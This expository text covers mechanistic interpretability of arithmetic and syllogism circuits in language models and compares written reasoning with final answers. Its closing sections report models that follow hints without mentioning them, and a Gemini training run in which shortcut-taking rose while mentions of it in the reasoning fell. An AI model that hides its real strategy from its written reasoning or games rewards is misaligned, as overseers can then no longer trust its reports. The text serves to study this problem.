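In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a large collection of heuristics inside Llama 3 8B. They studied how it completes arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. The model receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits.

To find the parts of the network involved, the researchers replaced one part's activation with its activation on a different sum, and measured how much the probabilities of the answers to the two sums changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to do the arithmetic.

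Nikankin and colleagues then recorded when each of these neurons was active across all pairs of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. If more than 60% of the problems that activated a neuron were ones a heuristic was expected to cover, they assigned the neuron to that heuristic. They classified 91% of the top neurons this way.

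Several heuristics together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 160, and a third boosts numbers that end in 8. The correct answer, 158, is the only number that all three boost.

The researchers switched off neurons to test whether the heuristics actually produce the answers. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy, which had been 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums that heuristic applied to, and by less on other sums. Accuracy did not fall further because each sum also relied on other heuristics. When the researchers instead switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

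They also compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the sums it got wrong had more neurons whose heuristics applied. But together those neurons gave less support to the correct answer, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they raised its score too little. The difference was small, so it probably explains only some of the failures.

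A model that gets most of these sums right would look, from its answers alone, as if it had a general procedure that occasionally slips. Its errors would not match any one heuristic on a researcher's list. If the model's collection of heuristics covered every sum up to 1,000, it would count as a general procedure for those sums by the definition used here. The natural next test would use larger numbers, but Llama 3 splits them into several tokens, so the model might fail on them for a different reason.

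The evidence from inside the model also has weaknesses. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by eye and note that their definitions may reflect human ways of describing numbers. They also warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

### A syllogism circuit

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, that complete syllogisms. Given "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are", the model was right if it gave C a higher probability than B. They traced a sequence of four steps:

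1. Early layers favor B, because the text "all A are" was followed by B the first time.
2. Several *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, detect that B appears in both premises.
3. Another head lowers the score of the repeated term, B.
4. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

Disabling the heads in this circuit lowered performance, and keeping only those heads restored it. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters, and with "each … is" in place of "all … are".

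Correct answers to this syllogism suggest that the model combines the two premises, but the circuit suggests that it uses a cruder strategy of avoiding the term that appears twice. The prompt "all B are A, all B are C, therefore all A are" would distinguish these strategies. It does not follow that all A are C, but a model that avoids the repeated term, B, should still prefer C. Kim and colleagues tested the model on invalid premises, but they made them by replacing one of the two Bs, which also removed the repetition.

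The difficulty profile hints at the early preference for B. Kim and colleagues report accuracy on all 15 forms that are valid in modern logic. In eight of them, one premise has the first term of the conclusion as its subject and the repeated term as its predicate, so the model can go wrong by reciting that premise. Accuracy averaged 29% on those eight, against 53% on the other seven. It was lowest, at 4%, for "all C are B, no A are B, therefore no A are", where repeating the second premise word for word gives the wrong ending, B. A researcher with only these accuracies could have guessed that the model tends to repeat a premise, but not that a later part of the network works against this tendency.

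With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was no longer sufficient when the premises were false, as in "all people are blond". Kim and colleagues also changed the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether the model prefers C to B. With letters, the average preference did not change, but with real words it weakened considerably. Like the overlapping internal directions for validity and plausibility in larger models, this weakening suggests that knowledge about the words affects the answer. It would have been hard to infer this from the accuracies of other models, because Llama 3.2 1B did better with true premises than with false ones (81% and 70%), while Pythia 410M did worse (40% and 51%).

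Models that give the same answers can also produce them by different mechanisms. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B were both right on every argument with letters. Llama lowered the score of the repeated term much as GPT-2 did, but Qwen did so at a different position in the text. A diagnosis based on those answers could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

### Strategies in written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show differences that don't appear in its final answers. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, gave five models 12 problems about colored marbles, five times each. For example, a model might be told that a box contains either a white or a black marble but not both, along with two statements linking other colors, and have to decide whether a conclusion follows. Two people labelled the strategy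 in each of the 300 responses and checked whether the reasoning was sound, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly.

In *supposition following*, the reasoner assumes that a certain marble is in the box and works out the consequences. In *chain construction*, the reasoner turns the premises into a chain of if–then statements. In the *compound strategy*, the reasoner combines premises into new compound statements. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy if the model always answered correctly when its reasoning was sound and guessed when it wasn't.

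| Model | Most common strategy (share of responses) | Right answers | Sound reasoning | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Supposition (60%) | 45% | 25% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | Supposition and compound (35% each) | 55% | 25% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | Supposition and chain (20% each) | 47% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Chain (37%) | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | Chain (50%) | 57% | 32% | 66% |

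Judged by their answers alone, all five models, which are now old, appear to have been guessing, since the conclusion followed in half of the problems. Their written reasoning shows that some of them often reasoned soundly, that they favored different strategies, and that many right answers came from unsound reasoning. The correlation between a right answer and sound reasoning was only 0.45. Every model was right less often than predicted in the last column, partly because the models sometimes reasoned soundly and then gave the wrong answer.

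The labellers' agreement shows that the strategies were easy to recognize in the text, but not that the text describes how the model reached its answer. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe what amounts to a recovery test for written reasoning. They trained models in a setting that rewarded following a hint, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is A", even when the hint was wrong. The models learned to follow the hints, but usually wrote arguments for the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. Someone reading those arguments would have missed the strategy, but could have found it by changing the professor's answer from A to B and checking whether the model's answer changed too. When the researchers trained the models to acknowledge such hints before rewarding them for following hints, the models mentioned them almost every time.

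Training can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google described such a case in October 2026, when it published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

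| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, but the solutions suggested it was taking more. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

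Released models may be affected as well. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the training reward, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This does not show that those models hide their strategies. But if a model's reasoning describes one strategy and its answers to conflict items fit another, the answers better predict what it will do on the next item.
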